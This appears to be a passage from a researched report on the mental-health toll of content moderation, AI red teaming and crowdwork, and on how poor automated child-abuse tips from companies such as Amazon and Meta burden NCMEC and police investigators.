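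Malgwi still thinks the support is poor, often no more than a beanbag chair or 15 minutes with a counsellor who does not understand the job. She helped found a workers' cooperative, Gammayyar, that would let moderators set their own working conditions and treat mental health care as a basic cost. She acknowledges that clients tend to choose the cheapest supplier. A cooperative that gives its members shorter shifts and proper therapy will have to charge more, so it needs at least a few AI developers willing to pay the higher price.

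### Hired by the task

Crowdworkers, who take single tasks through a website, have even less protection than employees of an outsourcing firm. In a case study of the labelling platform Remotasks in Kenya, Equidem found workers who had no social protection and faced sudden dismissal and unpaid overtime. A worker who labels abuse for one afternoon may have no counsellor and no manager to complain to.

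On RentAHuman, a marketplace that opened in February 2026, AI agents can hire people. An agent, a program that carries out tasks for a company or developer, searches profiles by skill, place and price, then posts a job. Workers are paid in cryptocurrency after they finish, according to Built In's *At RentAHuman, AI Is the Boss and Humans Are ‘Meatworkers’*.

RentAHuman counted more than 776,000 sign-ups when a lawyer wrote about it in JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026). Sign-ups are a poor measure of available work, and the platform does not seem to have published a count of completed jobs. A reporter tried to earn money there for two days in its first weeks and made nothing, as described in Ars Technica's *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (2026). The company's profile at its investor, Y Combinator, mentions collecting data for AI and robotics companies and an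 experiment with an AI-managed laundromat.

Hardly any of the jobs described so far are safety roles. For example, people have held up a street sign for a photograph or filmed an hour of ordinary life. The closest is checking whether a shop's address exists, which could protect a buyer from fraud if an AI agent requests the check before paying. Agents could in principle hire people for more serious checks, such as confirming that a machine has switched off or that an elderly customer is all right.

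Such jobs would send a worker to an unfamiliar place on a program's instructions, and it is unclear who would be responsible for the worker's safety. The agent cannot be an employer or pay damages. The company or developer behind it could, but the worker may not know who that is, and the platform can say that it only introduced the two parties. JURIST's commentary argues that the law is not ready for this. Kenyan courts have spent years on whether Meta is responsible for moderators who worked full-time in its software, and someone paid once to look at a shopfront would have a much weaker claim.

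## What reading harmful material does to mental health

Several research teams have studied moderators who were not part of the Kenyan lawsuits. They agree that many moderators are unwell, but disagree about how much of the harm comes from the material and how much from the rest of the job.

### How second-hand trauma arises

Secondary traumatic stress has much the same symptoms as PTSD after a direct threat and differs mainly in its cause. Since 2013, the American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual has allowed a PTSD diagnosis after repeated or extreme exposure to the details of other people's traumas. Exposure through a screen counts only if it is part of the person's job. *I've Seen Enough* (Gauthier, Ali and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence that second-hand trauma is less likely than direct trauma to lead to a lasting illness.

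*A model for secondary traumatic stress following workplace exposure to traumatic material* (Woodhams and Duran, 2024) explains the symptoms by adapting a theory of PTSD in which the central problem is a feeling that the danger is still present. A shocking image can leave a memory full of sights and sounds but with little sense of time or place. Something only slightly similar can then bring it back. The person may push the memory away or avoid whatever triggers it, but this stops them from learning that the trigger is harmless. *The Psychological Impacts of Content Moderation on Content Moderators* (Spence, Bifulco and colleagues, 2023) found signs of this pattern in interviews with 11 moderators who had reviewed material showing child sexual abuse. The material came back to them in situations that resembled what they had seen at work, and some avoided children. The theory may fit moderators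 imperfectly, because it was developed for first-hand trauma, usually from an event that was over, while moderators keep seeing more of the same material.

Vicarious trauma, in its stricter sense, is a change in beliefs. A moderator who never has a flashback may still come to see strangers as dangerous and the world as a darker place. *An exploration of the personal experiences of digital forensics analysts* distinguishes vicarious trauma from secondary traumatic stress, although many researchers use the two terms interchangeably.

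*Burnout* is a combination of exhaustion, cynicism and a feeling of achieving little. It has more to do with the amount of work than with its content, so a moderator who reviewed only spam could burn out. *Impact of Traumatic Material on Professionals in Analytical and Secondary Investigative Roles* cites studies of child-abuse investigators and similar staff that attribute burnout to heavy caseloads and short deadlines, and secondary trauma to the material itself. The two often occur together. In *Longitudinal comparison of psychological outcomes of professional content moderators*, Savio, Balammal and colleagues (2025) followed 311 moderators and found a correlation of about 0.7 between them, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Even so, an employer who cuts quotas without changing the material may solve only part of the problem.

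### The University of Washington study

Gauthier and her colleagues, psychologists at the University of Washington, collected data on two groups between June 2021 and August 2024. Microsoft funded the research, but the researchers say the company had no role in its design or analysis.

The first group was 166 moderators, recruited from contractors in India, Colombia, Mexico and the Philippines, who filled in a set of questionnaires once. They spent an average of three hours a day on potentially distressing material, and about two-thirds had handled material showing the physical or sexual abuse of children.

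The second group was 45 people in the Seattle area. Nineteen were moderators, and the other 26 worked in technical support or labelled data and did not expect to see anything distressing. The moderators and the other workers were similar in age, income and education. They filled in the same questionnaires and had clinical interviews, and the researchers repeated both after three months.

| | International moderators (166) | US moderators (19) | US comparison workers (26) |
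|---|---|---|---|
| Probable PTSD (questionnaire) | 25.9% | 26.3% | 15.4% |
| Probable depression (questionnaire) | 48.5% | 42.1% | 30.8% |
| Marked physical symptoms, such as headaches | 68.7% | 89.5% | 50.0% |
| Hazardous drinking (questionnaire) | 18.3% | 10.5% | 38.5% |
| Current PTSD (interview) | no interview | 1 person | nobody |
| Current mood disorder (interview) | no interview | 3 people | nobody |

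The moderators' questionnaire results were far worse than the general population's. In the surveys that Gauthier and colleagues cite, at most 8.4% of people had PTSD in a given year and at most 10.4% had major depression. But the comparison workers were also well above these levels, and their self-reported PTSD and depression did not differ significantly from the moderators'. The pandemic may have affected everyone in the study, and technical support is also stressful. The interviews confirmed few of the questionnaire results. Five of the 19 US moderators had probable PTSD by questionnaire, but only one had it by interview.

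Interviewers judged PTSD symptoms to be more severe in moderators than in comparison workers, but both groups averaged far below the level of illness. On a scale that runs to 80, the averages were about 5 for moderators and 0.04 for comparison workers. The effect size (d) of 1.50 is the study's most striking number and would normally indicate a very large difference. It means that the gap between the averages was one and a half times the typical spread of scores within the groups.

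The comparison workers also had little chance of scoring above zero. Interviewers rated symptoms only in people they judged to have been through a traumatic event. All 19 moderators qualified because of the material they reviewed, but only one of the 26 comparison workers did, although about two-thirds of them had reported a trauma on the questionnaire. That one worker scored 1, and the other 25 were counted as 0. The effect size is therefore good evidence that moderators had some mild symptoms, but it greatly exaggerates the difference between the two groups.

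The figures on depression also need to be read with caution. Gauthier and colleagues estimated that the moderators' risk of a current mood disorder was eight times that of the comparison workers, but only three moderators and no comparison workers had one. Eleven of the 19 moderators had had major depression in the past, compared with seven of the 26 comparison workers. Nobody had assessed the moderators before they started the job, so some of these episodes may predate it. Three months later the two groups no longer differed in depression, though interviewers still rated the moderators' PTSD symptoms as somewhat more severe.

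The study is good evidence that many moderators are in distress. It is weaker evidence that moderation caused it, as the researchers acknowledge.

### What predicted harm

How many hours a day people spent on distressing material did not predict how severe their PTSD or depression was in either group. Gauthier and colleagues conclude that how the work is organised and how people respond to it matter, not just the amount of material. They also point out that the hours hardly varied. Most of the moderators spent about four hours a day or less on such material, probably because employers had set limits, and the most common answers were two hours in the international group and three in the American one. With so little variation, the study could not show whether longer daily exposure makes symptoms worse.

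Workplace culture mattered less than the paper's conclusions suggest. The researchers measured it with 13 statements such as "Wellness is part of my company's culture". Moderators who rated their employer worse were somewhat more depressed but did not have more severe PTSD. The American workers' ratings at the start of the study predicted neither condition three months later.

Stress and avoidant coping, such as drinking to cope or giving up on coping, were more consistent predictors. The best predictor was how often people had negative thoughts such as "I'm a loser". However, the researchers were to some extent predicting symptoms from other symptoms, because often having such thoughts is close to a symptom of depression, and avoidance is one of the defining symptoms of PTSD.

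It is also hard to tell whether the symptoms came first, since a depressed moderator may judge an employer more harshly, feel more stressed by ordinary life and withdraw from other people. The follow-up helps a little, because negative thoughts and avoidant coping at the start predicted worse symptoms three months later. But the researchers do not seem to have adjusted for how ill people were at the start, and someone who was ill then would probably have scored badly on every measure both times. These results are a reasonable basis for offering moderators help with stress and coping, but not for letting anyone review violent material for eight hours a day.

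### Labour conditions in Africa

In *Beyond Content Exposure*, Abdelkadir, Yang and colleagues (2026) put much more of the blame on employers. They surveyed 134 current and former moderators from 12 African countries, most of whom had worked on TikTok or Meta's platforms, and interviewed 15 of them. Their team included former moderators, among them Malgwi, who founded the moderators' cooperative.

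Abdelkadir and colleagues found that 55% of the African moderators they surveyed had moderate-to-severe or severe psychological distress. The moderators' average score on a ten-question distress scale was 21.9, about twice the average of 10.7 among 160 moderators from other regions in a 2025 survey, *Content Moderator Mental Health and Associations with Coping Styles*. The difference is so large that conditions in Africa probably are worse, but differences in how the surveys recruited people may have widened the gap. Abdelkadir and colleagues recruited through moderators' own online groups, many of whose members belong to a union, while the other survey drew on a technology company's pool of workers. Unhappy workers are more likely to join such groups, and workers recruited through a company may be less willing to admit that they are unwell.

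In the interviews, moderators described working conditions that can make exposure harder to bear. Several had come to Kenya from other countries, and their work permits had expired while their employer was supposed to be renewing them. One said he was terrified whenever he saw a police officer. Another had to keep refreshing an empty queue because the software tracked his activity. Nondisclosure agreements kept moderators from telling their families what they had seen. A South African woman who had reviewed footage of rapes and murders stopped taking evening walks and no longer trusted taxi drivers. Her reaction is close to vicarious trauma in the strict sense.

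All 15 moderators found their company's wellness programme unhelpful. Their most common complaint was that what they told counsellors reached their managers. One counsellor tried to help a moderator by getting her to describe and imagine the image that had upset her. Another moderator calculated that two therapists could see at most 42 people a day between them, on a shift of more than 200 people. Some therapists passed on moderators' concerns about working conditions, but senior managers did not act on them. Some programmes are better received. Abdelkadir and colleagues cite the 2025 survey, in which about 61% of moderators at an Asian outsourcing company said its wellness service made them feel valued or heard.

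Fifteen interviews are enough to show how bad conditions do damage, but not how much of the distress they explain. The survey's statistical model included exposure to harmful content, but not pay, work permits or trust in counsellors. Moderators rated their exposure on a seven-step scale, from rare to several times a day, and each step up was associated with 0.9 more points of distress. The difference between the bottom and the top of the scale is about 5.4 points, a quarter of the average score. This result makes it hard to blame only the employer or only the material. The African moderators' exposure also varied more, which may explain why Gauthier and colleagues found no effect of hours.

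Former TikTok moderators had an average distress score of 21.1, compared with 17.2 for current ones. Abdelkadir and colleagues see this as evidence of lasting trauma, which fits the interviews. But the most distressed moderators may have been the most likely to leave. Losing the job may also have added to their distress, since former moderators who had found other work scored about four points lower than those who had not.

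### People who test AI systems

Builders also employ *red teamers*, who try to make an AI system produce harmful output so that the builder can fix the weakness before others exploit it. According to *When Testing AI Tests Us* (2025), a red teamer helps create the disturbing material by playing a role and talking to the model until it produces harmful output. The red teamer then writes up the result and starts again. The paper also reports that four of Meta's red teamers asked the audience at a 2024 hacker convention to "be kind to your red teams".

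*AURA* (Zhang, Amores and colleagues, 2024) is an early study of this work. In the summer of 2023, the researchers surveyed 67 people who moderated content, labelled data or tested AI systems, nine of whom did red teaming, and interviewed 22. One person read white supremacist blogs to learn how people there talk, then used this knowledge at work. Moderators review material that someone else made, but red teamers get the model to produce it. The researchers found that the better red teamers did their job, the worse they could feel about themselves for having done so. This is a form of *moral injury*, the distress that comes from doing, witnessing or failing to prevent something that violates one's own moral beliefs.

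Some red teamers worked from a list of prompts that other people had written. One was relieved not to have thought of the prompts. A developer could easily offer such a list to all its testers, though a tester who used only old prompts would miss new weaknesses.

The red teamers spent a median of 15 hours a week on harmful content, while most of the 67 people surveyed spent 30 to 40. Across the whole group, people who spent more hours a week on such content slept worse, and the link was slightly stronger for hours worked without a break. Even that link accounted for only about 18% of the variation in sleep quality, and on average people rated their sleep between fair and good.

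Nine red teamers are far too few to show how common PTSD or depression is in this job. Gauthier and colleagues think red teaming could carry similar risks, but they did not study red teamers. Builders could measure the rates fairly cheaply by giving testers standard PTSD and depression questionnaires before they start and every few months afterwards, as long as an outside researcher kept the answers.

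### Blurred and grey images

Facebook lets moderators blur images or turn them grey, which ought to make them less upsetting. *Evaluating image modification as a harm reduction approach in content moderation* (Lewitzka, Liebeknecht and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized experiment that tested this with 309 people recruited through a crowdwork website. Each person judged whether 32 images, most of them disturbing, broke Facebook's rules. About a third saw the originals, a third grey versions and a third blurred ones. Afterwards they read science articles for five minutes and pressed a key whenever one of the images came to mind.

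Neither change to the images helped. Mood and anxiety worsened by about the same amount in all three groups, and people who had seen altered images had as many intrusive memories, and found them as unpleasant, as people who had seen the originals. People may have filled in what they could not see. Those shown blurred images said they had put a lot of effort into imagining the missing details.

In a second experiment, 365 people chose their own format. About 70% chose the originals, and half of them said they wanted to judge the images accurately. Most of those who chose blurred or grey images believed the change had softened them, but their mood and anxiety were no better than those of people who chose the originals, and they rated their intrusive memories as slightly more distressing. The most likely explanation is that more sensitive people chose the altered images. The result is also a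 reason for caution about surveys that ask workers whether a tool helps. In Zhang and colleagues' survey, people who worked longer without a break rated blurring as more useful, but this does not show that it protected them.

Hardly any of the participants were professional moderators, and half an hour with still images is much milder than months of violent video. In a 2019 trial that Lewitzka and colleagues describe, 76 professional moderators felt more positive after two weeks of grey images than after two weeks of colour, but another 37 felt less positive after two weeks of blurred images. Neither change reduced negative feelings, and the moderators knew what the researchers were testing. In a 2020 study, people acting as moderators were in a better mood if they could adjust the blur on each image with a slider than if they saw the originals. An adjustable blur is therefore worth testing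 on professionals.

Moderators also worry about mistakes. One told Abdelkadir and colleagues that greying out part of an image made her miss violations, which lowered her accuracy score. Participants in Lewitzka and colleagues' experiments correctly judged about 13.5 of 14 clear violations in every format, but they had no quota to meet.

### Shorter exposure and rotation

An employer can limit how long anyone works on the worst material, or move people to milder work for weeks at a time. Gauthier and colleagues recommend both but tested neither, and they call for research on how changing these limits affects workers' health. The case for limits rests on two correlations, both in the expected direction. Greater exposure went with more distress in the African survey, and more hours without a break went with poorer sleep in Zhang and colleagues' study.

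A limit also spreads the exposure over more people. If a company has 100 hours of violent video to review each week and cuts the limit from 20 hours per person to 10, ten people watch it instead of five. The total harm falls only if the second ten hours do more damage than the first, or if a shorter week gives people time to recover. Both seem likely, but these studies don't show whether the right limit is two hours a day or four. Workers like those at Sama would also lose their bonus for explicit material when they were rotated off it.

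### Counselling, training and colleagues

TaskUs, an outsourcing company, gives its moderators paid time during their shifts to practise skills such as calming themselves and controlling their attention. Savio and colleagues, who work for TaskUs, followed 311 moderators through this programme. On a scale from 10 to 50, the moderators' secondary traumatic stress was 21.1 when they were new and 21.2 about a year into the job. Burnout rose by a little over one point, and resilience fell by just under one.

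Stable scores are encouraging in a job like this, but the study had no control group, so the scores might have stayed stable without the programme. TaskUs also screens applicants for psychological resilience before hiring them. Only 131 of the 311 participants completed the last survey. These 131 had averaged 20.2 for secondary traumatic stress at the start, compared with about 21.8 for the others. Some of the others had joined too late for a third survey, but the worst affected may also have left.

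The researchers argue that it would be unethical to deny moderators the programme to create a control group. This is a fair objection to giving some moderators nothing, but TaskUs could compare two versions of the programme, as the researchers suggest. It could also introduce new sessions at randomly chosen sites a few months before the other sites.

The most impressive trial results come from a treatment for intrusive memories that nobody seems to have tested on moderators. In *A digital imagery-competing task intervention for stopping intrusive memories* (Beckenstrom, Bonsall and colleagues, 2026), British health-care workers briefly recalled one traumatic memory and then played Tetris for 20 minutes, concentrating on rotating the blocks in their heads. The game is thought to compete with the memory for the capacity to picture things. A researcher guided the first session, and people could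 repeat the exercise on their own.

The trial randomly assigned 99 people who had at least three intrusive memories a week. In the fourth week, the median number of intrusive memories was 0.5 among those who had played Tetris, and 5 both among those who had listened to Mozart and among those who had received only their usual care. An earlier trial with 86 intensive-care staff, *Reducing intrusive memories after trauma via an imagery-competing task intervention*, had a similar result, with medians of 1 with the intervention and 10 without it. Putting Tetris in the break room would probably not be enough. *A summary review of the development of using a brief imagery-competing task* explains that the method's developers do not expect the game to work without the rest of the procedure.

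Moderators would be good candidates for such a trial. Those in Gauthier and colleagues' international group had an average of 13 work-related intrusive memories in two weeks, about twice the number needed to join the trial. But a nurse may be haunted by a few deaths, while a moderator has seen thousands of images, so treating one memory at a time might be too slow.

Support from colleagues costs less, and there is some evidence that it helps. International moderators who had told more people about their work had less severe PTSD and depression, though this may be because people who feel well find it easier to talk. A red teamer in Zhang and colleagues' study valued group therapy because others had been through the same things. Everyone in that survey had access to professional support, but only five of the nine red teamers had used it. The African interviews suggest that a simple way to improve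 counselling is to use therapists from an outside company who do not report to the moderators' managers.

### Handing the worst material to AI

AI already removes most of the content that breaks platforms' rules. According to Lewitzka and colleagues, human moderators still judge roughly 700 to 2,000 less clear-cut items a day. Moderators in the African interviews wanted AI to deal with the most extreme material without any person seeing it, and to sort the rest by type so that they would know whether the next video showed an accident or a suicide. Sorting has some support from the theory of PTSD that Woodhams and Duran use, in which people are more likely to store an event with its context if they could anticipate it.

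Automation can reduce the total exposure and still make the remaining jobs worse. Suppose that a platform has 10,000 items a day to review, 500 of them disturbing, and that each moderator gets through 700. AI then takes over most of the harmless items and more than half of the disturbing ones:

| Invented example | Before AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|
| Items that people review | 10,000 | 700 |
| Disturbing items among them | 500 | 200 |
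| Moderators needed | about 14 | 1 |
| Disturbing items per moderator | 35 | 200 |

In total, the moderators see 60% fewer disturbing items. Thirteen of them see none because they have lost their jobs, and the one who remains sees nearly six times as many as before. The outcome depends on which items the AI can settle. The remaining work would become milder if the AI were best at recognising extreme violence and left people to judge sarcasm and political insults, but worse if it mostly cleared away the harmless items. Builders and platforms could show the effect by publishing how many disturbing items each moderator sees before and after automation.

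AI systems also create new material to check. Some of the people Zhang and colleagues interviewed already reviewed AI-generated text and images, and one worried about a model that classified sexual terms differently each time it ran. Another thought people would have to stay involved in red teaming because it deals with the newest technology. That was in 2023, and AI models have since become far better at this kind of work, so developers may now be able to let them do much more of the testing. A person would still have to read some of the results to know whether the tests had worked.

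One former moderator in the African study did not expect AI ever to be fully reliable. He proposed keeping the most dangerous material in a separate queue for a few people, who would get longer breaks and special treatment. In the invented example, a platform could keep six moderators on the 700 remaining items instead of one. Each would then see about 33 disturbing items a day, slightly fewer than before the AI was introduced, and could spend the rest of the shift on something else. The platform would still need fewer than half its original number of moderators.

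## Child-abuse investigators and automated tips

When a moderator or a program finds signs that someone is sexually exploiting a child on an American platform, the company has to report it. Analysts at the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), a private nonprofit, read the report first, and then police detectives do. Both groups would be doing this work without AI, but the companies whose software produces many of the tips decide how many to send and what to put in them.

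### From a detector to a detective

Software finds known abuse images by turning each picture or video into a *hash*, a short digital fingerprint, and comparing it with the hashes of files that people have already identified as abuse. Some hashes match only identical files, while others also match files that look similar. New images and sexual conversations have no hash on file, so companies need classifiers, moderators and users' complaints to find them.

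The company then reports to the CyberTipline, NCMEC's online reporting system. NCMEC received 21.3 million reports in 2025, all but about 170,000 of them from companies, according to its *2025 CyberTipline Report*. Its software recognises files its analysts have already labelled, which leaves the analysts more time for new ones. NCMEC classes a report as a "referral" if it has enough information for police to act on, usually the user's details, the images and a possible location. It classes a report as "informational" if it has too little information or concerns a viral image that many people have already reported.

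Most American reports go to one of several dozen regional police groups called Internet Crimes Against Children task forces, which can investigate a report, pass it to local police or close it. Although only 9% of the reports in 2025 came from the United States, NCMEC traced 1.9 million to a particular state, an average of 38,000 per state, or just over 100 a day in each.

*Challenges in the Online Child Safety Ecosystem* (Grossman, Pfefferkorn and Shah, 2024) describes a typical morning for a task force detective, based on interviews with 66 people at platforms, NCMEC, police forces and civil society groups. Eight new reports are waiting. The detective spends 30 minutes studying a horrific video of a young child for clues to who uploaded it, then realising that the same user appeared in another platform's report, which has already gone to local police. Three more reports concern a well-known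 meme of a naked child who is not in need of rescue, and closing them takes another 15 minutes. At five minutes each, 100 such reports would fill a detective's whole day.

NCMEC tries to make sure detectives see the most urgent cases first, and it escalated more than 53,000 reports in 2025. In a letter to NCMEC, Grassley (2026) cites the organization's testimony that it was getting more than 1,400 reports a day about children at imminent risk. If that rate held all year, NCMEC escalated roughly one in ten of those reports.

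### The duty to report

Under the U.S. Code's *Reporting requirements of providers*, a company must report apparent child abuse images as soon as reasonably possible once it has "actual knowledge" of them. It has no duty to look for them, and it has "sole discretion" over whether to include the suspect's identity, the location or the image itself in its report. NCMEC must make every report available to law enforcement, even if it contains little information.

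The U.S. Congress's REPORT Act (*Revising Existing Procedures On Reporting via Technology Act*, 2024) extended this duty to child sex trafficking and the online enticement of children. It also raised the maximum fine for a platform with at least 100 million monthly users from $150,000 to $850,000 for a first failure to report, and from $300,000 to $1 million for later ones. Companies must now keep the reported material for a year instead of 90 days, which gives police more time to ask for it.

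The Act led companies to report crimes that they had mostly not been reporting. Shehan (2026), in *Testimony of Staca Shehan*, told a Senate subcommittee on NCMEC's behalf that companies' reports of child sex trafficking had risen from 8,480 in 2023 to 105,877 in 2025. But Congress set fines only for failing to report, not for false or useless reports. The fines apply only to companies that fail "knowingly and willfully", so a moderator who dismisses a doubtful image in good faith should not put the company at risk. Still, a company's lawyers have little reason to advise against reporting, since a needless report takes the company almost no effort and it is the police who have to check it.

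NCMEC also has limited power to demand better reports. A court has ruled that NCMEC is part of the government or its agent. Grossman and colleagues explain that if NCMEC told a platform what to search for and report, courts might treat the platform as a government agent too. Judges could then exclude the evidence the platform found. NCMEC can therefore advise and complain, but it has to be careful about giving instructions.

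### Files that nobody has opened

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution, which generally requires police to get a warrant before a search, does not apply to private companies. If a company employee has already looked at a file, police may look at it without a warrant, as long as they do not go much further than the employee did. Courts disagree about whether this also holds when only software has examined the file.

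This situation is common because companies do not always open a file that matches a known hash. According to the court opinion reproduced by FindLaw, Google sometimes has an employee confirm the match and sometimes reports the file immediately, on the grounds that someone there has presumably seen the same or a very similar image before. Skipping the check saves time and spares an employee from seeing the image, but a detective may then need a warrant to open the file. In Grossman and colleagues' example, the detective gets a warrant and finds the same meme again.

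Federal appeals courts disagreed in 2026 about whether police need a warrant to open users' files. In March, Judge Thacker of the Fourth Circuit wrote that people keep their expectation of privacy in files on a private Google Drive account, and the court held that police needed a warrant to open them. In July, the Eleventh Circuit (2026) held that Google's hash match counted as a private search, so police could open the file without a warrant. *CA11* (2026), a note on a legal website, groups the Fifth and Sixth Circuits with the Eleventh, and the Second and Ninth with the Fourth.

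State courts face the same problem. Wisconsin State Public Defender's *In eagerly awaited decision SCOW holds that police did not exceed scope* (2026) describes a video that Snapchat reported although nobody there had watched it. NCMEC did not watch it either, but found that its hash matched visually similar files that people had already categorised. Two police officers then watched the video before anyone sought a warrant, and the Wisconsin Supreme Court accepted this. The defendant asked the US Supreme Court to hear the case, and the State of Wisconsin's *Brief in Opposition* (2026) urged the Court not to.

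A detective in a state without a clear ruling will probably get a warrant, because a mistake could ruin a prosecution. A company could make the warrant unnecessary by having an employee open the file first.

### The New Mexico testimony

Some investigators described their frustration in court in early 2026, when New Mexico's attorney general took Meta to trial. Bloomberg Law's *Meta Jurors Weigh $2 Billion Fine in New Mexico Kid Safety Trial* (2026) reports that the state accused the company of failing to disclose the dangers of child sexual exploitation on its platforms. Investigators testified that many of the tips they got from Meta were "junk". Sergeant Benjamin Zwiebel, a witness from the state's Internet Crimes Against Children unit, described Meta as unhelpful in dealing with cybercrime, according to Hughes's *Meta not helpful on cybercrimes, New Mexico justice official says* (2026).

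Fallon McNulty, who runs NCMEC's Exploited Children Division, wrote to Meta in 2023 to warn that its reports lacked credibility with the police, according to Hughes (2026) in *New Mexico jury hears about child sexual exploitation on Meta Platforms*. Meta kept sending the same viral images and memes. When criminals had taken over someone's account, its reports identified only the original owner, so detectives investigated the wrong person. At the time, about two-thirds of the task forces were declining Meta's tips.

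This is alarm fatigue affecting whole institutions. If the task forces that declined Meta's tips did in fact leave them unread, they also missed the real cases among those tips.

New Mexico was suing Meta, so its witnesses had reason to focus on the worst tips. None of this testimony shows how many tips were useless. McNulty's criticism is harder to dismiss, since Meta has long given NCMEC money. She said under cross-examination that Meta's reporting had improved over roughly the last two years, though she had described a "severe decline" in the quality and quantity of reports in 2024.

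### NCMEC's complaints about eight companies

Senator Chuck Grassley, who chairs the Senate Judiciary Committee, wrote to NCMEC on 2 March 2026 to ask which companies reported badly. NCMEC replied on 16 March with a list of faults at eight companies, which had together sent more than 17 million reports in 2025, or 81% of the total. Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases New and Disturbing Information on Online Child Exploitation* (2026) summarises them:

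| Company | Reports in 2025 | Main faults, according to NCMEC |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | nearly 11 million | Thin reports on enticement and trafficking; duplicates; violent material unrelated to child exploitation |
| TikTok | over 3.6 million | Routine reports of unrelated material |
| Amazon AI Services | about 1.1 million | No location or suspect in any report |
| Snapchat | over 752,000 | Too little substance in reports about chats |
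| Discord | nearly 490,000 | Missing locations and account details; unrelated adult material and gore |
| X.AI | over 135,000 | More than 90% originally not actionable |
| Grindr | over 111,000 | Location information in only 4% |
| Roblox | over 65,000 | Victims not identified; too few reports of sadistic exploitation |

The companies failed in different ways. TikTok sent too much. The Washington Times (2026) reported that its tips included pictures of adults and of clothed children, and someone had to look at each of these to rule it out. Grindr may have been reporting real crimes, but 93% of the reports it marked high priority had no location, so NCMEC could not tell which police force to send them to. Police closed 28% of Facebook's reports and 36% of Instagram's because they had too little information to open an investigation.

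NCMEC's list of "poor reporters" also includes Lightspeed Systems, a school monitoring company. None of its 1,549 reports had location information that police could use, even though Lightspeed could presumably have at least named the school district.

Some companies had shown little urgency. TikTok told NCMEC it had other priorities and could not say when it would fix the problem. After Grassley wrote to the companies in April, TikTok promised several improvements within 60 days, which suggests that the obstacle had not been mainly technical.

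### Amazon's 1.1 million reports

Amazon's reports came from scanning public web data it had collected to train AI models, not from watching its customers. Amazon checks this data for known abuse images and removes anything the scan flags before training. In 2025 the scan flagged 1,098,047 items, and Amazon reported all of them to NCMEC. Amazon (2026) told Grassley in April that people had since reviewed the items and confirmed 4,376 as abuse material. It withdrew the other 1,093,671 reports as false.

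The precision was therefore 4,376 out of 1,098,047, or about 0.4%. The invented chatbot detector's precision was 8%, about twenty times as high.

Amazon's letter does not explain how a search for known images could produce so many errors. Amazon may have accepted loose matches to be sure of keeping abuse images out of its models. Wrongly deleting a million harmless pictures from a vast collection does almost no damage, so loose matching would be sensible for cleaning training data. But it is a bad way to decide what to report, because someone else has to handle every report. Amazon could have removed everything the scan flagged and reported only the images that people had confirmed as abuse.

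Amazon could also have discovered the problem by checking a random sample of 1,000 flagged items, of which about four would have been real. At 20 seconds per item, one reviewer could have done this in under six hours. Reviewing all 1,098,047 items at that pace would take about 6,100 hours, or roughly three years' work for one person, which is a modest expense for Amazon.

Detectives probably spent little time on these reports, because there was nothing in them to investigate. NCMEC said that none were actionable. An Amazon representative had told it that the company's systems were "intentionally designed not to collect or retain" information about the content or the user. If the reports had looked like ordinary tips and detectives had spent five minutes closing each one, the work would have taken about 91,500 hours, which is a year's work for more than 40 people.

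NCMEC's staff probably bore more of the burden. They had to receive and classify the reports, make them available to federal agencies, and try to get better information from Amazon. NCMEC has not published how many hours this took. Amazon points out that it supports NCMEC with money and technology, which may have covered some of the expense.

The children in the 4,376 confirmed images also lost out. NCMEC normally asks websites to take such images down, but it needs to know where they are. In 2025, websites took an average of 2.6 days to remove an image after a notice. Amazon says it later gave NCMEC the web addresses it had, so some of the images may have stayed online for months longer than necessary.

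The false reports also distorted the public figures. Amazon made 1.1 million of the 1.5 million reports connected with generative AI that NCMEC counted in 2025. Anyone who took the total as a measure of how often people used AI to exploit children would have got a figure nearly four times too high. The problem is serious even without Amazon's reports, since the remaining 400,000 or so include more than 182,000 reports of offenders possessing, making or trying to make abuse images with AI.

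### Meta's reply

In its letter of 19 May, Meta said it was disappointed by NCMEC's account and had already fixed many of the faults. It attributed a wave of duplicates in mid-2025 to expanded scanning on Instagram. The gore came from a fault in how its systems bundled several files into one report. NCMEC had pointed this out in late October 2025, and Meta made a first fix in December.

Another problem involved software that estimates a user's age. Meta reported suspicious conversations as possible exploitation when an account holder claimed to be an adult but the software estimated that they were probably a child. Its reports did not adequately explain why the user might be a child, so detectives could not persuade a judge to let them demand the account's records. They also had too few staff to make welfare checks on such thin evidence. Meta has since added an explanation, profile text and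 at least 30 messages from the conversation to its reports. In December 2025 it also began to mark cases in which the software's estimate was the only evidence that the user was a child.

According to Meta, a coding error at NCMEC sent the task forces reports that NCMEC was supposed to class as informational. The reports belonged to a category called "Unsolicited Obscene Material Sent to a Child", which the two organisations introduced in September 2025 for sexual conversations without aggravating features. Meta says it discovered the error in January 2026, and that correcting it cut the number of reports without abuse images that reached the task forces by about 45%.

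If that figure is right, detectives had received many reports over about four months that Meta and NCMEC had agreed the police did not need. The figure comes from Meta, which had an interest in sharing the blame. It doesn't excuse the earlier memes and duplicates, but a company can label its reports correctly and still overwhelm the police if the labels don't work for the people receiving them.

Meta and NCMEC also disagree about when Meta should escalate a child's suicidal thoughts. NCMEC faulted Meta for failing to do so on 11 occasions, and Meta answered that NCMEC had asked it to escalate only the most urgent cases. Both may be correct, since narrower alert criteria will usually exclude some children who need help.

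### The August finding

In August 2026 NCMEC told Grassley that all eight companies had "significantly" improved their reporting. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley's Big Tech Investigation Yields Child Safety Results* (2026) lists the changes. Amazon now has people confirm what its scans of the public web find before reporting it, and its reports include the web address and the file. TikTok sends much less unrelated material and talks to NCMEC every two weeks. Grindr has resent about 7,000 old reports with better location information and promised to do the same for about 54,000 more. Snapchat includes more of each conversation, and X.AI adds names, email addresses and, for AI-generated images, the user's prompt where relevant.

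Grassley's committee credits his inquiry with these results, and for TikTok and Amazon that seems largely fair. Other improvements began earlier. X.AI resubmitted its old reports in 2025, after NCMEC took its complaint to X Corp., which runs the social network X. Meta made several of its fixes before Grassley first wrote to NCMEC.

The committee's summary also has no figures for how many reports are now actionable. NCMEC depends on the companies' cooperation and takes money from some of them, so it has reason to soften its criticism, though it was fairly critical in March. The share of reports with a usable location would be a better test, and NCMEC already publishes enough each year to compare that share with 2025's.

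### Missed children and wasted hours

A good tip can save a child within hours. Shehan testified that NCMEC received a report in February 2026 with images of the sexual abuse of a baby boy. Its analysts judged that the images were new and used data embedded in the files to find a possible address in Louisiana. Investigators there identified the baby and arrested the offender within five hours of receiving the referral. Cases like this give companies a reasonable argument for reporting anything that might be real.

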